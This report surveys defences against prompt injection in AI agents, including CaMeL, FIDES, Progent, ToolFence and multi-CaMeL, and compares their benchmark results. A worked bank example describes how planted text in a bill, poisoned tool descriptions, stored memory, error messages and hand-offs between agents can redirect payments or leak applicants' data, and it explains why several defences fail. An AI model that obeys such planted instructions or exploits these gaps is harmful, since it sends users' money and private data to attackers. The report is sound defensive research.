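The task figures come from runs without an attack. Averaged across the four environments, FIDES with checks had a completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with checks, but about 34 points lower than the ordinary agent without them. Hiding values in variables therefore recovers only part of the utility lost by adding checks.

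The counts of zero successful attacks are weaker evidence than they look. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A bank wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would use. Costa and colleagues also adjusted the attack counts by hand, while AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The policies they tested didn't check tool arguments, so the result doesn't show that FIDES would have caught a false account number in a bill. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would catch it, but would also block the genuine number if it came from the bill.

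All such systems depend on someone assigning the initial labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### CaMeL and the electricity bill

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, in a paper called *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, and a custom interpreter (the code that runs the program) keeps track of where every value came from. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

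```
bill = read_file("december-bill.txt")
details = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account number and the amount due",
    bill,
    output_schema=PaymentDetails
)
send_payment(
    recipient=details.account,
    amount=details.amount
)
```

The first command opens the file that the customer named. The second has the quarantined model extract two values and return them in a fixed format. The last makes the payment. The privileged model writes all of these commands before the bill is opened.

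As the program runs, the interpreter attaches tags to each variable. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities. They record the source of a value and who may read it:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The file name | The customer's request | Yes |
| `bill` | The file | No |
| `details.account` | The quarantined model, from `bill` | No |
| `details.amount` | The quarantined model, from `bill` | No |

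The account number is untrusted because the interpreter derived it from an untrusted file. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the bank's policy. Suppose this is the saved-list rule, which requires the customer's approval for any account not on the list. What happens next depends on the bill:

- If the bill is genuine and the customer has paid this company before, the account is on the list and the €84.20 goes through.
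- If planted text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's account, the number isn't on the list. The interpreter holds the payment and asks the customer.
- If planted text asks for a second transfer, nothing happens, because the program contains only one payment.
- If the bill is genuine but comes from a new company, the interpreter has to ask the customer as well, because CaMeL's tags have the same blind spot as ToolFence's provenance rules.

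This policy does not restrict the amount. Planted text could make the quarantined model return €842.00 instead of €84.20, and the interpreter would send the right company ten times the amount owed. To prevent this, the bank would need another rule, such as a limit based on earlier bills.

The same separation could improve privacy. As Willison notes, the company that runs the privileged model receives only the customer's request, not the results of the tool calls. Extracting values from a bill is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the customer's computer. The bill's contents would then go only to the tools that need them.

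### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow the program written from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). If the program says to pay the bill only when it is overdue, planted text could make a bill look overdue, but couldn't make the agent email the customer's transactions to a stranger.

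Second, the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call. Control-flow integrity alone wouldn't prevent the loss of the €84.20, as the refund case shows, so protecting the recipient depends on the bank's policy. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain these policies, and that approval fatigue is a risk.

The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so planted text can still make a summary false, as in f-secure. It also applies only to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several CaMeL agents pass data to one another.

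Even for one agent, the privileged model must not receive untrusted text by any route. Ji and colleagues found a case in which it did. CaMeL's program failed while booking a restaurant, and the error message included text from an attacker's review. The privileged model read the message to repair the program, and then booked the attacker's hotel. A developer could close this gap in CaMeL's error handling by removing outside text from error messages.

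CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak through side channels, which are aspects of the agent's behaviour that indirectly reveal something about the data. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay the bill today if their balance is above €1,000, and next week otherwise. The payment doesn't state the balance, but the electricity company could learn something about it from the date. AgentCrypt prevents a similar leak in its salary example by encrypting the answer, but the company receiving a payment has to be able to see its date.

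FIDES has the same limitation. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what someone can infer from the order or timing of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical. It would essentially prevent the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. For example, an assistant couldn't make a payment after checking the customer's balance.

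### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that when CaMeL's developers tested it with OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Ji and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion with GPT-4o.

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. A bank would probably accept that for payments, where the extra computing costs little compared with a stolen €84.20. It might not accept it for sorting emails, which the assistant does often and where a mistake does less harm.

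Better models seem to reduce the loss of utility. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%, because o1 was better at working with variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a multi-agent extension of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. This makes sense, because writing a correct program before seeing any data is difficult. The extra token use may not fall in the same way, since the system still has to write the program and call a second model.

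### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance however good the model is. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if different data would require different tool calls or a different answer. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks. A program can use "if" statements to prepare for some differences in the data, but it can't prepare for a to-do list that the agent hasn't read yet.

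The designs handle this in different ways:

| Design | What the planner can read | Can untrusted data change the steps? |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | The request, app descriptions and app results | Yes, within the apps on its list |
| ACE | The request | Only by selecting a branch of the program |
| f-secure | The request, tool descriptions and trusted results | No |
| FIDES | The request, tool descriptions and trusted results, plus untrusted results if it gives up some permissions | Yes, as far as the policy allows |
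| CaMeL | The request and tool descriptions | Only by selecting a branch of the program |

FIDES has the most developed compromise. Its planner can ask the quarantined model a question about untrusted text and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. Such an answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label and orders the types by how much they can carry:

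yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email but not on free text from the same email. In one example, the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, and the planner creates the entry without reading the details.

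The bank could use a fixed list for payments. Instead of requesting an account number, the planner could have the bill's sender selected from the customer's five saved recipients. Planted text might still cause a payment to the wrong saved recipient, such as the water company instead of the electricity company, but it couldn't introduce the attacker's account.

Even a short answer can do harm if an important action depends on it. For example, an attacker who can change a "no" to a "yes" can cause a payment to be made. There is also little evidence of how well restricting answers works in practice, because Costa and colleagues left it out of the version they tested, considering it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

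Another system, PFI, asks the user for approval before the planner receives untrusted data. This lets the agent complete more tasks, but the user then has to recognise malicious instructions, which the separation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Better planning models won't recover every lost task. Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because it can't distinguish the customer's instructions from an attacker's.

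## How do the defences compare under the same tests?

Most published results for these defences come from their own developers, who used different models, attacks and tasks. CaMeL's 77% utility, for example, comes from a test with OpenAI's o3, while most of FIDES's results come from GPT-4o. A bank therefore can't use these results to determine which design would leave its assistant more useful.

### Nine defences on the same benchmarks

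In November 2025, Ji and colleagues published a comparison of nine defences on the three common benchmarks. They ran eight of them on GPT-4o. The ninth, Meta SecAlign, is a trained model, so they compared it with the Llama model it is based on. The table gives average attack success over all three benchmarks, then the figures for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). Utility, tokens and time come from AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacker present.

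| Defence | Average attack success | AgentDojo | ASB | Utility | Tokens | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 23.69% | 15.62% | 31.04% | 80.41% | 8,020 | 4.98 |
| LlamaFirewall | 9.13% | 1.74% | 13.75% | 77.32% | 16,438 | 13.98 |
| Tool Filter | 4.59% | 2.39% | 6.35% | 70.10% | 5,251 | 4.28 |
| IsolateGPT | 0.12% | 0.52% | 0.00% | 37.11% | 4,358 | 13.36 |
| ACE | 0.10% | No data | 0.12% | No data | No data | No data |
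| CaMeL, automated parts only | 4.81% | 1.21% | 7.15% | 59.79% | 5,083 | 17.30 |
| Task Shield | 0.43% | 0.94% | 0.32% | 83.51% | 501,294 | 17.23 |
| MELON | 2.67% | 0.24% | 4.12% | 72.07% | 53,338 | 13.81 |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 72.17% | 8,272 | 3.95 |
| Progent, model-written rules | 4.63% | 2.72% | 6.30% | 77.32% | 9,165 | 16.35 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 45.91% | 6.04% | 60.56% | 28.87% | 24,929 | 28.03 |
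| Meta SecAlign (Llama 3.1 8B) | 11.77% | 2.74% | 17.52% | 29.90% | 23,343 | 28.49 |

Tool Filter has a model pick the tools a task needs and hides the rest from the agent. ACE has no utility figure because it can't handle multi-turn conversations.

Every defence reduced the attack success rate, but some of the lowest rates need qualifying. Progent checks each tool call against a policy, and with hand-written rules it stopped every attack. Ji and colleagues point out that those rules contain a lot of prior knowledge. A bank wouldn't know its attackers' goals in advance, so the results with model-written rules are probably a better guide for it. That version let 4.63% of attacks through and took about four times as long, because a model had to write the rules.

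IsolateGPT had an attack success rate of 0.12%, but its utility was 37.11% (36 of the 97 tasks). An agent that fails at most of its user's tasks will probably also fail at many of an attacker's, as Command R+ did in 2024.

Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL with everything that needs manual configuration disabled, so their result covers its separation of planning from untrusted data but not the policies meant to protect arguments such as a payment's recipient. CaMeL's average attack success rate depends heavily on ASB, which supplied about 63% of the attack runs. ASB includes attackers' tools that closely resemble the ones a task needs, and a plan can include the wrong one. On AgentDojo alone, CaMeL's attack success rate was 1.21%.

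The ranking changes with the benchmark for other defences too. MELON did better than Task Shield on AgentDojo and much worse on ASB.

Task Shield, which checks whether each call serves the user's request, had the highest utility and a very low attack success rate. But it used about 62 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. If a task cost 2 cents without a defence, it would cost about $1.25 with Task Shield. Banks might accept that for a large payment, but few would pay it each time a customer asks for a balance.

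Ji and colleagues blame false alarms for most of the utility lost with defences that inspect an agent's inputs or actions. The false alarm rate was roughly 10% in most cases. Losses also varied across tasks. With CaMeL, the agent completed 12 of the 16 banking tasks, compared with 15 when undefended, but only 5 of the 20 travel tasks, compared with 14. A bank could therefore lose less utility than the average suggests, although a difference of three tasks out of 16 is small.

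GPT-4o dates from 2024. Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and report consistent results, but that model is no longer current either.

### Six causes of failure

Two of the researchers read the logs of the attacks that succeeded and sorted them by cause:

1. Loose control over tool selection. ACE chose an attacker's market data tool because it did a similar job to the right one.
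2. Loose control over tool parameters. IsolateGPT's plan allowed a payment, so the refund could go to the attacker.
3. Incomplete isolation. An attacker's text reached CaMeL's planning model in an error message.
4. Errors of judgement by a checking model. LlamaFirewall's model talked itself into approving an unwanted account.
5. Gaps in the policy. Progent's model-written rules sometimes restricted a tool but not its arguments.
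6. Poor generalisation by trained models. Ji and colleagues suspect that Meta SecAlign learned from attacks in documents and not from attacks in tool results.

Their example of the fifth cause is AgentDojo's own version of the electricity bill, where the model's payment rule left out the recipient, which let text in the bill redirect the money.

Ji and colleagues regard the first four causes as design flaws and the last two as gaps in configuration or training. This division may understate the problem with policies, because somebody has to get the policy right for every new kind of request, whereas a developer can fix CaMeL's error messages once.

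They then adapted attacks to the first two causes and ran 949 of them on AgentDojo. Attack success rose from 0.48% to 1.91% for IsolateGPT, from 0.84% to 3.37% for LlamaFirewall, from 1.05% to 3.06% for Tool Filter and from 0.95% to 1.90% for CaMeL. These are large relative increases, but the rates remained low. Some of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because AgentDojo's code couldn't recognise the adapted attacks and a language model had to judge them instead.

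### Why static tests mislead

A filter tested on AgentDojo's standard attack can score perfectly by recognising a few phrases that recur in that attack, but an attacker who rephrases the text will get past it. A developer can produce such a filter unintentionally by repeatedly adjusting it until its score improves.

A good score can also come from the model rather than the defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that the makers of newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, trained them on widely used attack templates. Any defence added to such a model will appear to work. Scores also depend on which template is used. In tests by Ji and colleagues on AgentDojo, one of four stock templates succeeded against undefended GPT-4o 3.66% of the time, and another 47.69%.

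Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. They argue for testing defences against the strongest possible attacker, as is normal in cryptography. A team that briefly runs a borrowed, general attack program against its own defence hasn't met that standard.

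Two things limit what this result implies for a bank. Ma and colleagues note that all twelve defences rely on prompts, training or filters, so the study doesn't show whether access rules or separated planning would fail in the same way. They also note that the attackers sometimes had information an outsider would lack, such as a defence's internal scores.

Ji and colleagues defend the use of fixed templates by arguing that most real attackers have little computing power and know little about their target. That fairly describes someone who plants the same text on thousands of web pages. The argument is less convincing for payments, where one successful attack can earn enough to pay for many failed ones.

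Even among static tests, a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In tests that Li and colleagues ran for ToolFence with the model Qwen3-max, the filter PromptArmor held attack success on AgentDojo to 0.8%, and CaMeL to zero. On AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, the rates were 60.3% for PromptArmor and 35.2% for CaMeL. From the AgentDojo results alone, the two defences would have seemed almost equally secure.

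### Ten defences against attacks that adapt

AutoDojo was designed to make adaptive testing cheap enough for routine use. For each of the attacker's goals, a language model gets six rounds to improve an attack. It can observe whether an attempt succeeded, but not which defence the agent has or what the agent was thinking. Ma and colleagues used it to test ten defences with five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The results for GPT-4o-mini show the largest changes:

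| Defence | Utility without an attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
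| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

ProtectAI and DataFilter filter tool results. DRIFT plans the task in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan. ROPE normally allows a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user.

In some rows, the adaptive attacks did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to return a newly written attack, even if an existing one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the more realistic estimate.

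The input filters weakened the most when attacks were adaptive. PIGuard, a small classifier trained to recognise planted instructions, stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. In banking, the attack success rate rose from zero to 56.3%, not far below the 67.4% for an agent with no defence. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced utility with this model by 23 percentage points, or about a third.

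CaMeL resisted attacks best. No more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded with any of the five models, but its agents completed 26.3% to 52.6% of their tasks, compared with 63.2% to 89.5% for undefended agents. Progent offered a more practical balance between security and usefulness. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 0.5% to 7.7% of the time, and it reduced task completion by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. DRIFT was less consistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, but 9.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it reduced task completion by 30 points.

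Attacks succeed much more often when the user's request leaves more open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the recipient, and 54.2% when outside content determined the action. The electricity bill example belongs to the middle group. Ma and colleagues explain that when the user asks the agent to act on whatever it finds, an attacker's text can look like ordinary task information, so a filter has no basis for removing it. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with the other filters and with no defence.

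Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request, partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data when the request doesn't name an action. This stops the attacker from changing anything, but may also stop the agent from completing the to-do list.

Ma and colleagues ran each test once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so ROPE's good results need independent confirmation. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence it faces, so an attacker who had studied CaMeL or Progent closely might do better.

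### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, designed an attack specifically for Progent. It targeted the model that updates Progent's policy during a task, since the rest of the system is ordinary code that can't be persuaded of anything. They ran the agent and the policy writer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The figures are averages over three runs:

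| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was less successful than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the changes meant to mislead the policy writer also made the text less likely to influence the agent. They tried only one hand-written template and didn't optimise it with a program. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because every attack on the small model failed there even without a defence.

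Progent's drawbacks were much larger here than in its developers' tests. Utility under attack didn't change in banking, but it fell by more than half in Slack and by almost half in the office tasks. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, so the loss of utility might be smaller with a stronger model.

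LaunchSafe has an interest in the result because it builds its own security tools on the same principle of enforcing rules outside the model. The study is also preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say that a smarter attack using only permitted actions might still succeed.

### Longer and less predictable tasks

AgentDojo may make planning in advance look easier than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require this. The tasks involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each also includes a third-party instruction that the agent should follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

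The first figure in each cell is utility without an attack, and the second is attack success:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

CaMeL completed none of these tasks because it writes its program before it reads anything, and none of them can be fully planned that early. Its zero attack success rate therefore doesn't show whether it is secure, since an agent that did nothing would also score zero.

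Progent can change its policy during a task, but with more than 30 tools to choose from, its model often assigned the wrong permissions. The mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every tool the agent needed. DRIFT did better because its validator can approve steps that weren't in the original plan, but DRIFT still lost 15 to 27 points of utility. Three of AgentDyn's six authors also developed DRIFT.

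These results may exaggerate the problem for a bank whose customers can answer questions. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because stopping to ask would have counted as a failure. In normal use, a customer could approve a wider policy in Progent. That would probably let the agent complete some of the tasks it failed in the tests, but the customer would have more prompts to read.

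Meta SecAlign had the best balance of any defence in the study, with 55.0% utility and 9.0% attack success. The Llama model it was trained from completed only 10.0% of the tasks without an attacker, so most of the gain in utility must come from something other than resistance to injection. Ma and colleagues later tested ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, which completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against ROPE and 12.7% against Progent. The result suggests that long tasks don't rule out a usable defence, but it comes from ROPE's own developers.

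AgentDyn is a weaker test of security than of utility. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models, which they attribute to their belief that research on attacks now lags well behind research on defences. In their survey of recent papers at leading conferences, 79% of the work was on defences. Leading conferences are only part of the field, however, and the surveys of early 2025 concluded the opposite. Li, Wen and colleagues also found almost none of the defences ready for deployment, despite the larger number of papers on them.

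### Protection, cost and strongest test

None of these comparisons include AgentGuard, PrivacyAsst or GuardAgent. The benchmarks wouldn't suit PrivacyAsst, because they measure whether an attacker can redirect an agent, not what a tool's provider can read. GuardAgent could in principle run on AgentDojo if someone supplied suitable rules, and AgentGuard could if someone turned its findings into enforceable rules.

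The table lists the most demanding test for each approach. Percentages in the last column are attack success rates unless otherwise noted. A low rate is weaker evidence that a defence works if the test was static rather than adaptive.

| Approach | What it protects | Main cost | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unsafe workflows (AgentGuard) | Against harmful combinations of tools | Work before deployment; effect on utility unknown | Not tested on these benchmarks; tried on one coding agent |
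| Encryption (PrivacyAsst) | User data, from the companies that run the model and tools | Tools need encrypted versions of their models | Not tested on these benchmarks |
| Guard that writes code (GuardAgent) | Access rules and other stated rules | About a minute per run | Not tested on these benchmarks; judged 81.4% and 84.8% of recorded runs correctly in ShieldAgent's tests |
| Guard that judges each call (Task Shield) | Against calls that don't serve the user's request | 62 times the tokens | Lightly adapted attack: 5.37% |
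| Input filter (PIGuard) | Against planted text it can recognise | 23 to 44 points of utility | AutoDojo: up to 28.0% |
| Trained model (Meta SecAlign) | Against instructions in outside text | Requires control of the model | Adaptive attacks: above 90% |
| Access rules (Progent) | Against calls and arguments the policy forbids | 4 to 11 points of utility on AgentDojo, up to 47 on AgentDyn | AutoDojo: up to 7.7% on AgentDojo's tasks, up to 12.7% on AgentDyn's |
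| Rules with provenance (ToolFence) | Against arguments from the wrong source | 1.63 times the running time | AgentLAB, static: 20.1% to 38.3% |
| Isolated apps (IsolateGPT) | Against calls to apps outside the plan | 43 points of utility | Adapted attack: 1.91% |
| Separated planning (CaMeL) | The planned steps, and the arguments if policies cover them | 25 to 51 points of utility on AgentDojo, every task on AgentDyn | AutoDojo: up to 1.8% |

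## Which threats do most defences leave out?

Most of these results assume that the attacker controls only the text that tools return. Ji and colleagues state this explicitly. Following the Progent and CaMeL papers, they trust everything else the agent can access, including its memory, the tool descriptions and the operating system. The assumption fits the electricity bill example, where the attacker can change only a file. It fits less well when an agent loads tools from strangers, remembers earlier sessions or passes work to other agents.

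Other researchers draw the line in different places:

| Text the agent reads | Ji and colleagues | Narisetty and colleagues | Li and colleagues (ToolFence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | Trusted | Untrusted by implication | Untrusted, apart from schemas the developer controls |
| Stored memory | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The user's request | Trusted | Trusted, with a warning that this can be wrong | Trusted |

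### Poisoned descriptions and look-alike tools

CaMeL keeps tool results away from its planning model, but the planner still reads the tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat those descriptions as trusted in their definition of control-flow integrity. If a poisoned description makes the planner add a second transfer that sends the customer's money to an attacker, the agent can still satisfy the definition.

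CaMeL also relies on tool descriptions more than an ordinary agent does. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the result's format to every description.

The MCPTox benchmark tests attacks that put malicious instructions in a tool's metadata. The instructions can reach the agent before any tool runs, and a filter that checks only tool results will miss them.

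ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions from 38.1% to 6.1% with Qwen3-max. It helps because a poisoned description can't grant permission for a harmful call, even if it leads the agent to propose one. But someone still has to review the tools first, and the scanners that could help are unreliable.

A malicious tool doesn't need a deceptive description to be selected if it does roughly what the task requires. When a user asked how recent economic changes had affected clients' investments, ACE selected an attacker's market analysis tool instead of a market data tool. Tool Filter had a similar problem.

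Both defences check whether a tool's function fits the task. An attacker's tool can pass this check if it really does analyse markets, even if it also sends the clients' data to its owner. Ji and colleagues suggest controlling where tools come from as well as what they do, but they didn't test this. The best available evidence for this approach comes from Progent, whose hand-written rules stopped these attacks once its developers used their knowledge of which tools to trust. A bank could similarly list approved providers, but it would have to keep checking that their tools hadn't changed.

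### Memory that outlasts a session

An agent with long-term memory can store planted text in one session and act on it weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that an attack called MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries, had an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often the attack got its records into memory, not how often those records caused harm.

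Suppose planted text makes the bank's assistant save the attacker's account number in memory as the electricity company's. The next month, the customer asks the assistant to pay the company, and it takes the account number from memory. If the developer treats memory as a trusted source, even a rule that checks the number's source will allow the payment.

A developer can reduce the risk of memory poisoning by labelling each stored memory with its source. ToolFence also creates new permissions for every task and never stores them in the data, so an approval from one session can't authorise an action in another. Its low attack success rate on Agent Security Bench is some evidence that it helps, since Li and colleagues used that benchmark to test memory poisoning.

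Slow attacks have received less attention than immediate ones. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of an agent that a threat affects and how long the threat takes to unfold. Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. Attacks that work across sessions through the ecosystem of third-party tools were among the threats with no published defence.

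These gaps are only a rough guide, because the survey covers just 18 defence papers and one person sorted them all. Chu doesn't claim any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper, so a single missed paper could fill an empty cell. The survey also found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ, that now covers at least part of this gap by testing delayed attacks on agents that handle several queries.

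### Text that the user pastes in

All three sets of assumptions in the table include a trustworthy user request. But a customer may paste a fake message from the electricity company into the chat and ask the assistant to deal with it. CaMeL's planner would then treat the attacker's text as part of the request, and Progent's model could write a policy that allows payments to the attacker's account. Both defences would work as designed, but they would enforce a task that the attacker had helped to write. The banking task that got past ToolFence's strictest rules was a case of this kind.

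Narisetty and colleagues argue that the approach depends on correctly identifying the source of each piece of data, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies fully how to do this. In a real deployment, someone has to decide which email headers, parts of a message and other agents to trust. The chat software could mark pasted text as untrusted, but that wouldn't help if the customer retyped the account number. A rule that allows payments only to saved accounts would still work, because it doesn't depend on the request.

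### Tasks that outside text has to drive

An agent can carry out some requests only by letting outside text influence its actions. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email determines whether the agent acts, and it supplies the date, title and guests.

Under strict separation, an agent can't change the calendar in response to an invitation, even a genuine one, because an agent that has read untrusted text can no longer authorise a trusted action. This rule goes back to Biba's integrity model of the 1970s. CaMeL can get around part of the problem with an "if" statement, but the sender then controls what the entry contains. If the policy requires trusted values for calendar entries, the interpreter still has to block the entry.

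Other tasks need the agent to follow a third party's instructions. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails a one-time code to the user and requires it on a confirmation page. To log in, the agent has to follow the website's instruction to find the code and enter it. Relying on outside content also carries risk, since attacks in AutoDojo succeeded more often when requests left more to that content.

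The usual answer is to let the user make the final decision, as CaMeL does, but an attacker can then deceive the user, and frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. Suppose an assistant asks its user to confirm 30 calendar entries a week, and one in 500 is malicious. About three of the 1,560 prompts in a year would be malicious. A user who approved every prompt without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time but would let in every attack.

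Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users accept most permission prompts is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern legitimate actions, which a careful user would also accept. A better measure would be how often users reject prompts for malicious actions. The closest evidence in the studies discussed so far comes from Song and colleagues, whose 20 participants struggled to identify malicious servers in a mock registry, but choosing a server is a different decision from approving a calendar entry.

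A defence can also limit the damage from careless approvals. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks aimed at the model that updates Progent's policy succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, even with a simulated user who approved everything. But few of the AgentDojo tasks needed wider permissions, so the result may not apply to an assistant that handles emails and to-do lists all day.

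ToolFence's reviewing model spares users some approval prompts, but it replaces their judgement with a model's. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this area is that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do safely. They also propose counting how often a defence asks for approval, which would at least let developers compare the burden on users.

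### Several agents working together

A system of several agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents based on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained planted text.

1. The orchestrating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' details. Neither agent's planner saw the planted text, and both followed their original plans.
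2. The orchestrating agent put the summary into a written instruction to a notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request. Its planner read the planted text, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address as well as sending the Slack message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can use the result of one call in the next, as most useful agents can.

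The multi-CaMeL extension divides each message between agents into a written instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter doesn't allow anything derived from a tool's result into the instruction, and it keeps the record of each variable's source when the variable moves to another agent.

If the bank's assistant used separate agents for files and payments, the instruction might be to pay the amount in one variable to the account in another. Planted text in the bill couldn't add a second transfer, but it could still put the attacker's account number in the account variable, and the bank would need a policy to catch that. Multi-CaMeL preserves the information such a policy needs, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies.

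The evaluation of multi-CaMeL ran 949 attacks against each of five models on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The few attacks that succeeded against separate protection all used boundary laundering, so the main advantage of multi-CaMeL is that it closes this known gap by design.

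The table shows the share of ordinary MultiAgentDojo tasks that the agents completed with no attack present:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, on 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

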